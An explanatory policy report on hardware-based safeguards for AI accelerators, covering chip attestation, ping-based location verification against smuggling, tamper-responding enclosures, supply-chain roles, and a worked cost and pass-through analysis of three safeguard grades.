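# Paying for and certifying hardware-based safeguards on AI accelerators

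## What the safeguards are and who handles the chip

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centres. Hardware safeguards are security or safety functions that rely on the chip, its firmware or its enclosure, and not only on ordinary software. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and controls its parts. Recent accelerators have circuits that can prove the chip's identity and which firmware it runs. Researchers have proposed further safeguards, such as evidence of roughly where a chip is, or a casing that resists tampering by the chip's owner.

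Much of the demand for these safeguards comes from governments. The United States forbids Chinese companies to buy advanced accelerators without a licence, but officials have few ways to find a chip once it has been exported. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called the arrangement "kind of an honor-based system" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. For this reason, the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, contains provisions on verifying chips' location.

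Hardware safeguards mostly benefit people outside the sale. A cloud company buys accelerators for their computing power. Proof that its chips are not in Shanghai helps the export-control authorities and whoever those controls protect, but it does little for an honest buyer and harms a dishonest one. The buyer therefore has little reason to pay for the safeguard. The seller also has little reason to prove that the safeguard works, since customers will not pay extra for the proof and a published failure would embarrass the seller.

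Private and public interests overlap in places. An AI developer wants to keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators to prove their identity and firmware before anyone sends them sensitive data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add two benefits for sellers. Reliable evidence of location might persuade the US government to leave more countries open to sales, and a chip designer could catch customers who use cheap gaming chips for data-centre work against its terms. These are mostly reasons to adopt safeguards that work with the owner's cooperation, and they give buyers no reason to want a chip that defends itself against them.

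### Keys, firmware checks and casings

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks firmware before it runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. A security processor on the GPU starts first. Its built-in boot code checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. On boards that have one, a separate controller made by the company Microchip checks the same firmware from outside the GPU. The security processor then verifies the next processor's firmware, and each processor in the chain does the same for the one after it.

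A secure element is a tamper-resistant circuit, either a separate chip or part of a larger one, that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations. The term overlaps with "root of trust", which is a role that a secure element can fill.

A casing can be tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that someone has opened it, or tamper-responding, meaning it acts during the attack. In the tamper-responding design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), sensors in the casing trigger a wipe of the secret keys, and the response can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Which casing is needed depends on what the owner has promised, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). A tamper-evident casing is enough for claims about what a chip has already done, if an inspector can look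 at the casing. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responding one, because the owner could otherwise break the mechanism openly and carry on computing.

### How a chip attests

Attestation is a signed statement by one device about its identity and present state, which a remote party can check. It goes as follows, with details from the H100 as Gu and colleagues describe it:

1. During manufacture, a unique secret key goes into fuses on the chip, where nobody can later change it. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, which marks the device as a genuine Nvidia GPU.
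2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. It mixes these measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key, which it uses only for signing reports.
3. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs it. An H100 report has room for 64 measurements.
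5. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, so that a corrupted driver cannot slip in a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware version. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

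The random number prevents replay. Without it, an owner could record one good report and send it again every day after altering the firmware or selling the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses attestation in a different setting but reduces the verifier's work to the same three checks of signature, measurement and freshness. It adds that the result is only as reliable as the hardware vendor's infrastructure.

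That dependence is heavy here because Nvidia holds the root certificate, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. Outsiders can also see little of what they are trusting. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in its protected mode and got values from 1,042, but no public document explains what those registers do. They also found that some bookkeeping data travelled unencrypted between the processor and GPU, and reported this to Nvidia. The research team needed modified drivers to learn this much, and an ordinary buyer could not do the same work.

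A passed check means that a genuine chip with approved firmware responded just now. It doesn't show who is using the chip, what they are using it for, or whether the approved firmware is any good. Firmware quality is a matter for certification, in which a recognised body makes a formal statement about a product design rather than an individual chip.

### How a ping bounds distance

Attestation does not show where a chip is, but a clock can add that. A server at a known place, a "landmark", sends the random number, starts timing, and stops when the signed reply arrives. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

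distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because congestion, winding cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its reply use up part of the 10 milliseconds. An owner can hide a chip's position by slowing the reply, but this can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

How useful this is depends on geography. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, so a Singapore server can't get a reply over fibre from Shanghai in under 38 milliseconds, while a chip in Kuala Lumpur can reply in a fraction of that time. Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away, so a verifier there would need a round trip of under 2 milliseconds or several landmarks whose circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods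 at about 10 to 1,000 km. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the same paper notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signal, and GPS may not work inside a data centre.

Location verification can still be fooled. IAPS warns of "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. It defeats a verifier that converts delay into distance at typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the full 200 km per millisecond. A microwave link through air is faster still, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and would increase the 1,000 km in the example to 1,500. Signatures matter as much as timing. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data centre can impersonate any unauthenticated server the chip tries to reach, making a server on another continent appear to be 5 milliseconds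 away. Location verification also depends on the security of the chip's root of trust, because if someone extracts the secret key, any device near the landmark can answer in the chip's place.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*, customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia insisted that its GPUs contain no kill switch. Geofencing, which switches chips off based on their location, is a separate and more contentious function. It gives somebody the power to disable another party's data centre, and gives attackers a reason to try to seize that power, whereas location verification produces a report that someone must act on.

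### Three grades of safeguard

Safeguards differ greatly in what a maker has to change, so it helps to sort them into three grades.

The lightest safeguard is a firmware update to existing chips, together with ordinary software that uses the keys already inside them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service open to all its data-centre customers since May 2026, is an example. A small program on the server collects signed measurements from each GPU, and an Nvidia service checks them daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of GPU but offers this check, called attestation, only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper, the generation of the H100.

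A firmware update can add a safeguard to chips already in use, but only with the designer's help, because the chip accepts only firmware the designer has signed. A safeguard added this way is also exposed to any physical weaknesses the chip has. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common attack, a voltage glitch, in which the attacker disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks a signature. A chip without defences may then accept a forged signature. Nvidia's protections for the H100 do not cover attacks such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect a cloud customer's data from a curious operator, but less so when the operator is the suspect and can examine the chip in a laboratory.

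The next grade is an added or redesigned secure element. Petrie and Aarne propose a "guarantee processor", a small auxiliary chip that monitors the accelerator's operation and checks it against agreed rules. Building it into the main die makes it hard to remove but slow to deploy. They estimate that getting the change into all leading designs would take roughly one to four years. It would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar range for on-chip metering, with 18 months to four years of development and four more years for the chips to spread. A retrofit is quicker. Another manufacturer could replace the server's network card or management module with a version that contains the secure element, though an owner could disconnect such a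 part more easily.

The strongest grade of physical protection is a tamper-responding enclosure around a chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. Such enclosures already protect cryptographic devices that hold valuable keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, that held the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for such devices, as of April 2025. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model was broken. Engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to let out the large amount of heat that accelerators produce. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

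Ansari thinks that full tamper-proofing is the wrong target and proposes tamper evidence instead, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify declared nuclear material. This has a good argument behind it, since an owner might open one sealed accelerator unnoticed but could hardly open several thousand in a data centre with cameras. However, it assumes that inspectors have access to the chips, and they would have none to smuggled ones. A seal can accompany either of the lighter grades, so "enclosure" here means only the tamper-responding kind.

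### From the designer to the end user

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders a server of Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia, the designer, has more influence over the safeguards than anyone who handles the chips later. It decides what root of trust the chip contains, signs the firmware and runs the services that every later check relies on. A leaked signing key or a careless update would compromise every chip of that model at once.

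A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes the silicon. It could tamper with the design, or let chips be diverted before they receive any safeguard that the chipmaker adds later. Petrie and Aarne list protection against such diversion as an advantage of putting the secure element on the main die, since every chip then leaves the production line with one. The keys also need protection in the factory. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* shows a separate issuing authority for each facility that manufactures the network switches in its server racks, which should allow Nvidia to withdraw trust from one plant without rejecting the output of the others. Few companies would have to cooperate at this stage. O'Gara and colleagues name TSMC, Nvidia and the Dutch equipment maker ASML as the main points of concentration, and report that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced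 as of 2023.

Memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix supply the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that sit beside the processor. These stacks have little or no computing ability today, but their makers are trying to add some, which could let the memory take snapshots of a workload for later checking. The memory is also a target for attackers because it holds unencrypted data while the GPU works on it. The packaging company joins memory and processor into one dense unit, which already makes probing risky for an attacker. This company is also the natural choice to add a protective mesh at chip level.

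The server maker then mounts the accelerators with parts from many other suppliers, which adds more to check. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists four components with their own external roots of trust in the switch tray of one Nvidia rack system, plus another security chip that attests the operating system's start-up. A server maker could retrofit a secure element or add an enclosure, and could attest every part before shipping. It could also swap a part or ship to a customer it knows too little about. Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre in 2026, and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

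Distributors and resellers add nothing to the chip, but they know, or should know, who is buying it. They could record serial numbers and owners in a registry for use in later location checks. Chips are also most easily diverted at this stage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarises an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced restricted processors to China through shell companies, research initiatives and shipments via other countries in the region. To guard against tampering between the factory and the equipment maker, the chipmaker Infineon places a key in each of its chips at the factory. The equipment maker must then obtain a certificate online before it can take control of the root of trust and check that the memory holds nothing unexpected. This process detects altered chips, but not unaltered chips that have been diverted.

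The cloud operator has the chip in its building for years, so it has the most opportunity to help or interfere. It installs the monitoring software, lets inspectors in and controls the network through which every signed reply must pass. It can also stop replying. From outside, a silent chip could be smuggled, broken or switched off for maintenance, so any scheme needs a rule for how long a chip may stay silent before someone visits. Since late November 2026, Nvidia has required non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence service, which it says covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

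The end user often never sees the machine. A developer who rents it can demand attestation before uploading model weights, and is the only party in the chain with a self-interested reason to run that check. But a user in a restricted country can also rent a chip that is legally located in Malaysia. Attestation and ping checks will both pass because the chip is genuine and in its permitted location, so only an operator that knows its customers can detect the problem.

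The secret key remains inside the chip after the operator retires it. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a maker of test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted such secrets could in theory make another processor pass for the old one. Nvidia could prevent this by revoking the certificate of each scrapped chip, if the operator reports the scrapping.

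## What the safeguards cost

A hardware safeguard may cost almost nothing to install and still be expensive to live with. Its costs fall into five kinds:

- One-off cost is design, verification and certification spending that does not grow with the number of chips sold. Writing and testing a firmware update belongs here, and so do a laboratory's fees.
- Cost per chip is the extra material and assembly work in every unit, such as a secure element or a share of a sealed enclosure.
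- Running cost recurs for as long as the chips are in use. It includes servers, key management, inspections and the staff who look into alarms.
- Lost performance is computing power that the owner paid for but cannot use, because the safeguard takes up some of the chip's time, memory or power.
- Delay is what the maker and its customers lose when the safeguard holds up a product launch.

The designer pays the one-off cost at first and the operator bears the lost performance, though prices and contracts can shift either one to other companies in the supply chain.

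### A location scheme with no new parts

IAPS estimated that a software-only location scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The scheme needs no new parts, so the cost per chip is close to zero. The chips already have the hardware to communicate, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Fleet Intelligence also works without an added tracker, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register.

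Someone still has to run the servers that locate the chips. In the system that IAPS outlines, the operator rents landmark servers from cloud companies, and these ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. Several landmarks then ping a chip, typically 20 times each, and keep the fastest reply time. The system compares readings over hours or days before it flags a chip, to avoid accusing honest owners. IAPS cites two studies that achieved a precision of about 100 km, one with 80 landmarks in Europe and the other with 450 in the United States.

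Those numbers allow a rough check on the $1 million. If each server rents for $50 a month, 80 landmarks would cost $144,000 over three years and 450 would cost $810,000. Traffic would add little to this, since five landmarks each pinging 100,000 chips 20 times a day would handle only about 116 pings a second between them. The estimate is therefore believable for servers and code, but less so for staff, because the larger network would leave $190,000 over three years, too little for even one full-time engineer. A worldwide scheme would also need extra landmarks near sensitive borders and someone to examine each suspicious reading.

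Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. It credits research by Erich Grunewald's colleagues at IAPS, so this is apparently the same estimate.

Nvidia has already paid much of the one-off cost of safeguards for its newest chips, but Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation on the older Hopper chips. Supporting each older generation would take more engineering and testing for chips that Nvidia may no longer sell.

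### Pings or inspectors

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared ping-based checks with physical inspections. Its researchers started with five ways of locating a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

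The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of both methods and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The result holds in every scenario, but it is robust only within the range of inputs the researchers chose. It is also consistent with how repeated checks affect the cost of each method. Each visit by an inspector costs about as much as the first, and the findings start to go out of date when the inspector leaves, while another round of pings from the same servers costs almost nothing.

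The ranking can be firm even though nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. Call that number N. A method that finds a share p of those chips at a cost C makes pN ÷ C detections per dollar. Dividing the result for pings by the result for visits gives:

(p of pings ÷ p of visits) × (C of visits ÷ C of pings)

N has dropped out, so the ranking is the same for a thousand smuggled chips as for a million. This simple version assumes that both methods search the same pool of chips. It fails if inspectors have good tips about where to look, or if smugglers learn to beat only one method. The ranking also doesn't show whether either method is worth its price, which does depend on N.

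Detections per dollar is an incomplete measure of value because it leaves out deterrence. A scheme that deterred every smuggler would detect nothing and score zero. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". The measure also counts all detections equally, although an inspector finding an empty rack is stronger evidence than a failed ping, which is only a lead. This difference supports CSET's conclusion that the best system would combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

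*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which pings are the first check and a video or on-site inspection follows if something looks wrong. Avellar is more willing than CSET to accept video. Video needs fewer staff than a visit, but an owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. Pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so the chips have to be monitored some other way during that period.

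Inspections also compete for a small budget. The Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Avellar thinks even that amount would not fully close the agency's resource gap. IAPS's $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of the request.

Semiconductor Engineering describes another option, in which systems sold together keep checking that their neighbours still respond. This could reduce the need for distant landmarks, but it only shows that the machines are together, so the systems would still pass the check if a smuggler moved the whole group.

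### Lost performance and delay

These two costs depend on what a chip is worth. In its January 2026 sales data, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, used a price of $25,000 for an H100 or its successor, the H200. It used $12,000 for the older A100 and $12,500 for the MI300X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD. Prices have stayed in that range. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, describes AI chips as costing tens of thousands of dollars each.

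Blackwell chips cost more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, values one batch of about 80,000 chips at $2.5 billion and another of 50,000 at about $1.7 billion. Half of the larger batch and four-fifths of the smaller were B200s, a Blackwell model. If the rest were Hoppers and each model had the same price in both batches, a B200 cost about $36,000, although that figure may include other server parts. All of these are selling prices, and the chips cost much less to make, so an added part is a larger share of the production cost than of the price.

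If chips cost $25,000 each, a 1 per cent loss of performance across 100,000 of them wastes $25 million of hardware. That is 25 times the IAPS ceiling for the cost of an entire location scheme, so the size of the performance loss matters more than the cost of servers.

Pings should barely slow the chip, because it only has to sign a short message now and then. Confidential computing slows it more. It protects a customer's data from the operator of the machine, partly by encrypting whatever travels between the processor and the GPU. The slowdown is small for a job that keeps its data in the GPU's own memory and larger for one that constantly moves data back and forth. A buyer can measure it by running the same job with the protection on and off.

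Nvidia's location feature relies on its chips' confidential-computing functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In principle, a location check needs only the keys and the signature, so it need not carry the full overhead of confidential computing. A law or contract that made owners run all their work in protected mode would add overhead that location verification alone does not.

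Penalties can also reduce performance. IAPS suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failed checks, once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. If false alarms kept 0.1 per cent of the 100,000 chips idle, the owner would have $2.5 million of hardware sitting unused, more than the location scheme costs.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If a $25,000 chip has a useful life of four years, each month of use is worth about $520, so delaying 100,000 chips by a month costs up to $52 million. The loss is smaller if buyers can keep using older chips in the meantime.

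Delays are worse during a shortage because factories can't catch up afterwards. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that large US cloud companies say a lack of AI computing power is a significant constraint, and that they face growing backlogs for Nvidia's newest chips. Arguing against H200 exports to China, IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s if the supply of high-bandwidth memory cannot grow, since both chips use the same memory stacks. A safeguard that used up scarce parts or packaging capacity would also delay chips.

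A designer can avoid most of the delay by adding the safeguard to the next generation rather than the current one, but a change to the main die may then take years to reach all leading designs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* expects tamper-proof hardware mechanisms to need significant additional research and development, and favours ping-based checks in the meantime.

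### Three grades for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud company buys 100,000 accelerators at $25,000 each, for a total of $2.5 billion, and uses them for four years. Only the chip price and the cost of the location scheme come from published estimates. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the costs vary.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price per accelerator | $25,000 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
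| Location scheme for four years | $1 million | IAPS ceiling, reading "several years" as four |
| Site inspections | 10 a year at $25,000 each | Assumed |
| Design and certification of a secure element | $50 million | Assumed |
| Secure element | $20 per chip | Assumed |
| Key management for the secure element | $1 million a year | Assumed |
| Design and certification of an enclosure | $100 million | Assumed |
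| Enclosure holding eight accelerators | $5,000 | Assumed |
| Repairs that require opening an enclosure | 2 per cent of enclosures a year, at $10,000 each | Assumed |

Each grade includes the costs of the lighter ones. An enclosure needs keys that it can wipe, and location checks are still needed because an owner can still move a sealed machine. Lost performance and delay start at zero.

| Cost over four years | Firmware update | Secure element | Enclosure |
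|---|---|---|---|
| Design and certification | $0 | $50 million | $150 million |
| Parts | $0 | $2 million | $64.5 million |
| Location scheme | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Inspections | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Key management and repairs | $0 | $4 million | $14 million |
| Total | $2 million | $58 million | $230.5 million |
| Total per chip | $20 | $580 | $2,305 |
| Share of chip price | 0.08% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
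| Total if 2 million chips share the design cost | $2 million | $10.5 million | $88 million |
| Share of chip price in that case | 0.08% | 0.42% | 3.5% |

The cost per chip depends heavily on how many chips share the one-off cost. For the secure element, the total per chip falls by more than four-fifths when the one-off cost is spread over 2 million chips. That is a realistic number for Nvidia, which sold about 2 million H100s and H200s in the first nine months of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. AMD sold about 210,000 MI300Xs in the same period. A $50 million redesign would have added about $25 to each Nvidia chip, or 0.1 per cent of its price, and about $240 to each AMD chip, or 1.9 per cent. A rule that requires new silicon would therefore raise costs per chip most for Nvidia's smaller competitors.

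Most of the enclosure's cost, by contrast, recurs with every unit. If the design cost is spread over 2 million chips, a $1,000 enclosure would bring the total to 1.5 per cent of the chip price, and a $20,000 enclosure would bring it to 11 per cent. The enclosure's cost depends largely on how cheaply engineers can let the heat out.

Lost performance and delays could outweigh all of these costs. A 1 per cent loss of performance adds one percentage point to the cost of any of the three grades, raising the firmware update from 0.08 to 1.08 per cent of the chip's price. A one-month delay can add up to 2.1 points, about five times the cost of the secure element when 2 million chips share its design. If the chips were B200s at $36,000, the same dollar amounts would be nearly a third smaller as a share of price.

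### The cost of finding a smuggled chip

Any benefit depends on how many chips smugglers divert and how many of those a scheme would find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Together, it estimates, these chips had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate of computing power is roughly a third of China's total for AI and 3 per cent of the world's.

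Epoch estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. For the export-side estimate, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total for claims that may be false, and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the Chinese-side estimate, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

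The rough agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are less independent than they look. Both methods use several of the same news reports and probably count some of the same chips. Epoch also based its model of the Chinese side on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure too, to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

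The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch estimates it at 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote, with a median of about 25 per cent in both. Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all true, the total smuggled would be 375,000 at an 80 per cent detection rate and 3 million at a 10 per cent rate.

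Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the diversion that Epoch lists. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia has accounted for about 86,000 of them in its checks. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. Another discovery, or an acquittal, in a case this large would shift the whole estimate.

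Other sources document much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. The security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 374 Blackwells, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, but cautioned that such addresses can mislead and that the finding did not establish any violation. In response, Nvidia put the diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Court cases include only detected smuggling, so at Epoch's median detection rate, half of one per cent would become 2 per cent, which is not far from Epoch's own figure of 3 per cent.

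These shares give a rough cost per detection for the $2 million firmware grade. If smugglers divert 3 per cent of the 100,000 chips and the scheme finds half of them, it finds 1,500 chips at about $1,300 each. Scaling the 3 per cent to the ends of Epoch's interval gives about $3,000 and $550. With Nvidia's half of one per cent, the cost is $8,000. All these costs are well below the price of the chip, so the dispute over the scale of smuggling does little to weaken the case for the lightest safeguard.

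A high evasion rate would weaken the case for the scheme more. If the scheme found only 1 per cent of smuggled chips, each find would cost about $67,000 at the 3 per cent diversion rate. Running the scheme would not reveal the evasion rate, because the operator can count the chips it flags but not the smuggled chips it misses. Ten alarms in a year could mean that smuggling had nearly stopped or that smugglers had learned to fake the replies.

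The enclosure looks poor by the same measure. If it raised the share of smuggled chips found from half to all, it would find 1,500 more chips and add $86 million to the total cost, even with its design cost spread over 2 million chips. That is about $57,000 for each additional chip found, more than twice the price of a chip. An enclosure for the whole fleet therefore needs some other justification, such as proving that owners have kept promises about how they use the chips.

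Safeguards of every grade would be better value if they were targeted at the chips most likely to be diverted. If all the chips missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware were diverted, the diversion rate at that one customer was 37 per cent, about twelve times the 3 per cent used above. IAPS suggests that designers start with chips at particularly high risk of diversion.

Deterring smugglers might be worth more than detecting them, and grey-market prices can be used to estimate roughly how much deterrence would be enough. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so a smuggler can make $12,500 to $25,000 on a $25,000 chip before expenses. A safeguard that added more than this to the cost of smuggling each chip would remove the profit even if it caught no one.

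Whether location checks can do that depends on how the cost of evasion grows with the number of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the checks deter large data-centre projects in particular, since the smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is right if every chip takes separate work, such as extracting its secret key. But if one fast private link could shorten the delay for a whole data centre, a $10 million link serving 10,000 chips would add only $1,000 per chip.

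## Who bears the cost and who should

A law can make a company pay for a safeguard, but it can't decide who ultimately bears the cost. Suppose Congress makes Nvidia add a $100 part to every accelerator. Nvidia can recover some of the $100 by charging the cloud company that buys the chip more, and the cloud company can raise its own customers' prices. Economists call the final division of the cost its incidence. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches the buyer as a higher price.

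Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, restate a result from the 1870s that who bears a charge doesn't depend on whether the buyer or the seller pays it. If the law charged the cloud company $100 per chip instead of charging Nvidia, each chip would be worth $100 less to the cloud company. Nvidia's price would then be lower by just enough to leave both companies as well off as if Nvidia had been charged. The result holds for a monopolist as well as for a competitive market, but not for chips already sold. When a new rule makes operators run monitoring software on chips they bought last year, they can't go back and pay Nvidia less.

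### How the market divides $100

In a competitive market, no single seller can influence the price, and the split depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose buyers bear a share s of a small new cost. The price they pay rises in proportion to s, and what sellers keep falls in proportion to 1 − s. Purchases therefore fall by s times the elasticity of demand, and output falls by 1 − s times the elasticity of supply. The market clears only if the two falls are equal, which gives, with both elasticities as positive numbers:

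s = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The side of the market that responds less to price bears more of the cost. If supply has an elasticity of 2 and demand an elasticity of 1, buyers bear $67 of the $100 and sellers bear $33.

Nvidia does not sell in that kind of market. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives it about half of all the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. A dominant seller chooses its price, knowing that a higher one loses customers. In the simplest case demand is a straight line, p = a − bq, and every chip costs the same amount c to make. Profit, (p − c) × q, is then highest at:

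p = (a + c) ÷ 2

Only half of c enters the price, so a $100 cost raises it by $50.

Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist loses the full $100 on every chip it sells and that the buyer's $50 comes on top, so the two sides do not simply split the $100. For example, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, meaning that about three-quarters of its revenue remained after the direct cost of its products. At that margin, a $25,000 accelerator costs $6,300 to make and leaves $18,700. If Nvidia raises the price by $50, it absorbs the other $50 of the added cost on each chip. It also sells about 0.27 per cent fewer chips, given the elasticity of demand that such a margin implies for a monopolist, and the profit lost on those sales comes to another $50 for each chip it still sells.

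When chips are in short supply, buyers may pay nothing extra for a safeguard. Suppose memory supplies limit Nvidia to 2 million chips, and $25,000 is the price at which buyers want exactly that many. Nvidia would still charge $25,000 after adding a $100 safeguard to each chip, because a higher price would leave chips unsold. It would therefore bear the whole $100. Buyers would bear some of the cost only if it made Nvidia prefer to sell fewer chips than the limit allows, and $100 could do that only if Nvidia had wanted to sell barely more than the limit. A safeguard that used scarce memory or packaging capacity would raise the price, because fewer chips would reach the market and buyers would bid more for them.

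| Market | Rise in the buyer's price | Seller's loss per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive, supply twice as elastic as demand | $67 | $33 |
| Dominant seller, straight-line demand | $50 | $100 |
| Dominant seller that keeps a 74.8 per cent margin | $397 | $100 |
| Output limited by a shortage | $0 | $100 |

The third row shows why one-half should not be treated as a rule. If the elasticity of demand were the same at every price, a monopolist would keep its percentage margin constant and add almost $4 to the price for each $1 of added cost. That is an extreme assumption, but pass-through above 100 per cent does occur. *Pass‐through in a concentrated industry*, a study of cement, found that when cost increases affected the whole market, producers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition authority, concludes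 that a wide range of rates is possible even under monopoly and that few studies have measured how the rate varies with competition.

### Shortage prices and Nvidia's next price list

Chips were still scarce in late 2026. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, spoke of "demand far exceeding supply" on its November earnings call, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Nvidia has reasons to tell investors this, but rental prices support it. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that an H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

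CNAS traces the shortage to memory and to TSMC's production of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. New factories take two to four years to build. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Packaging was the main constraint in 2023 but has become less of one since.

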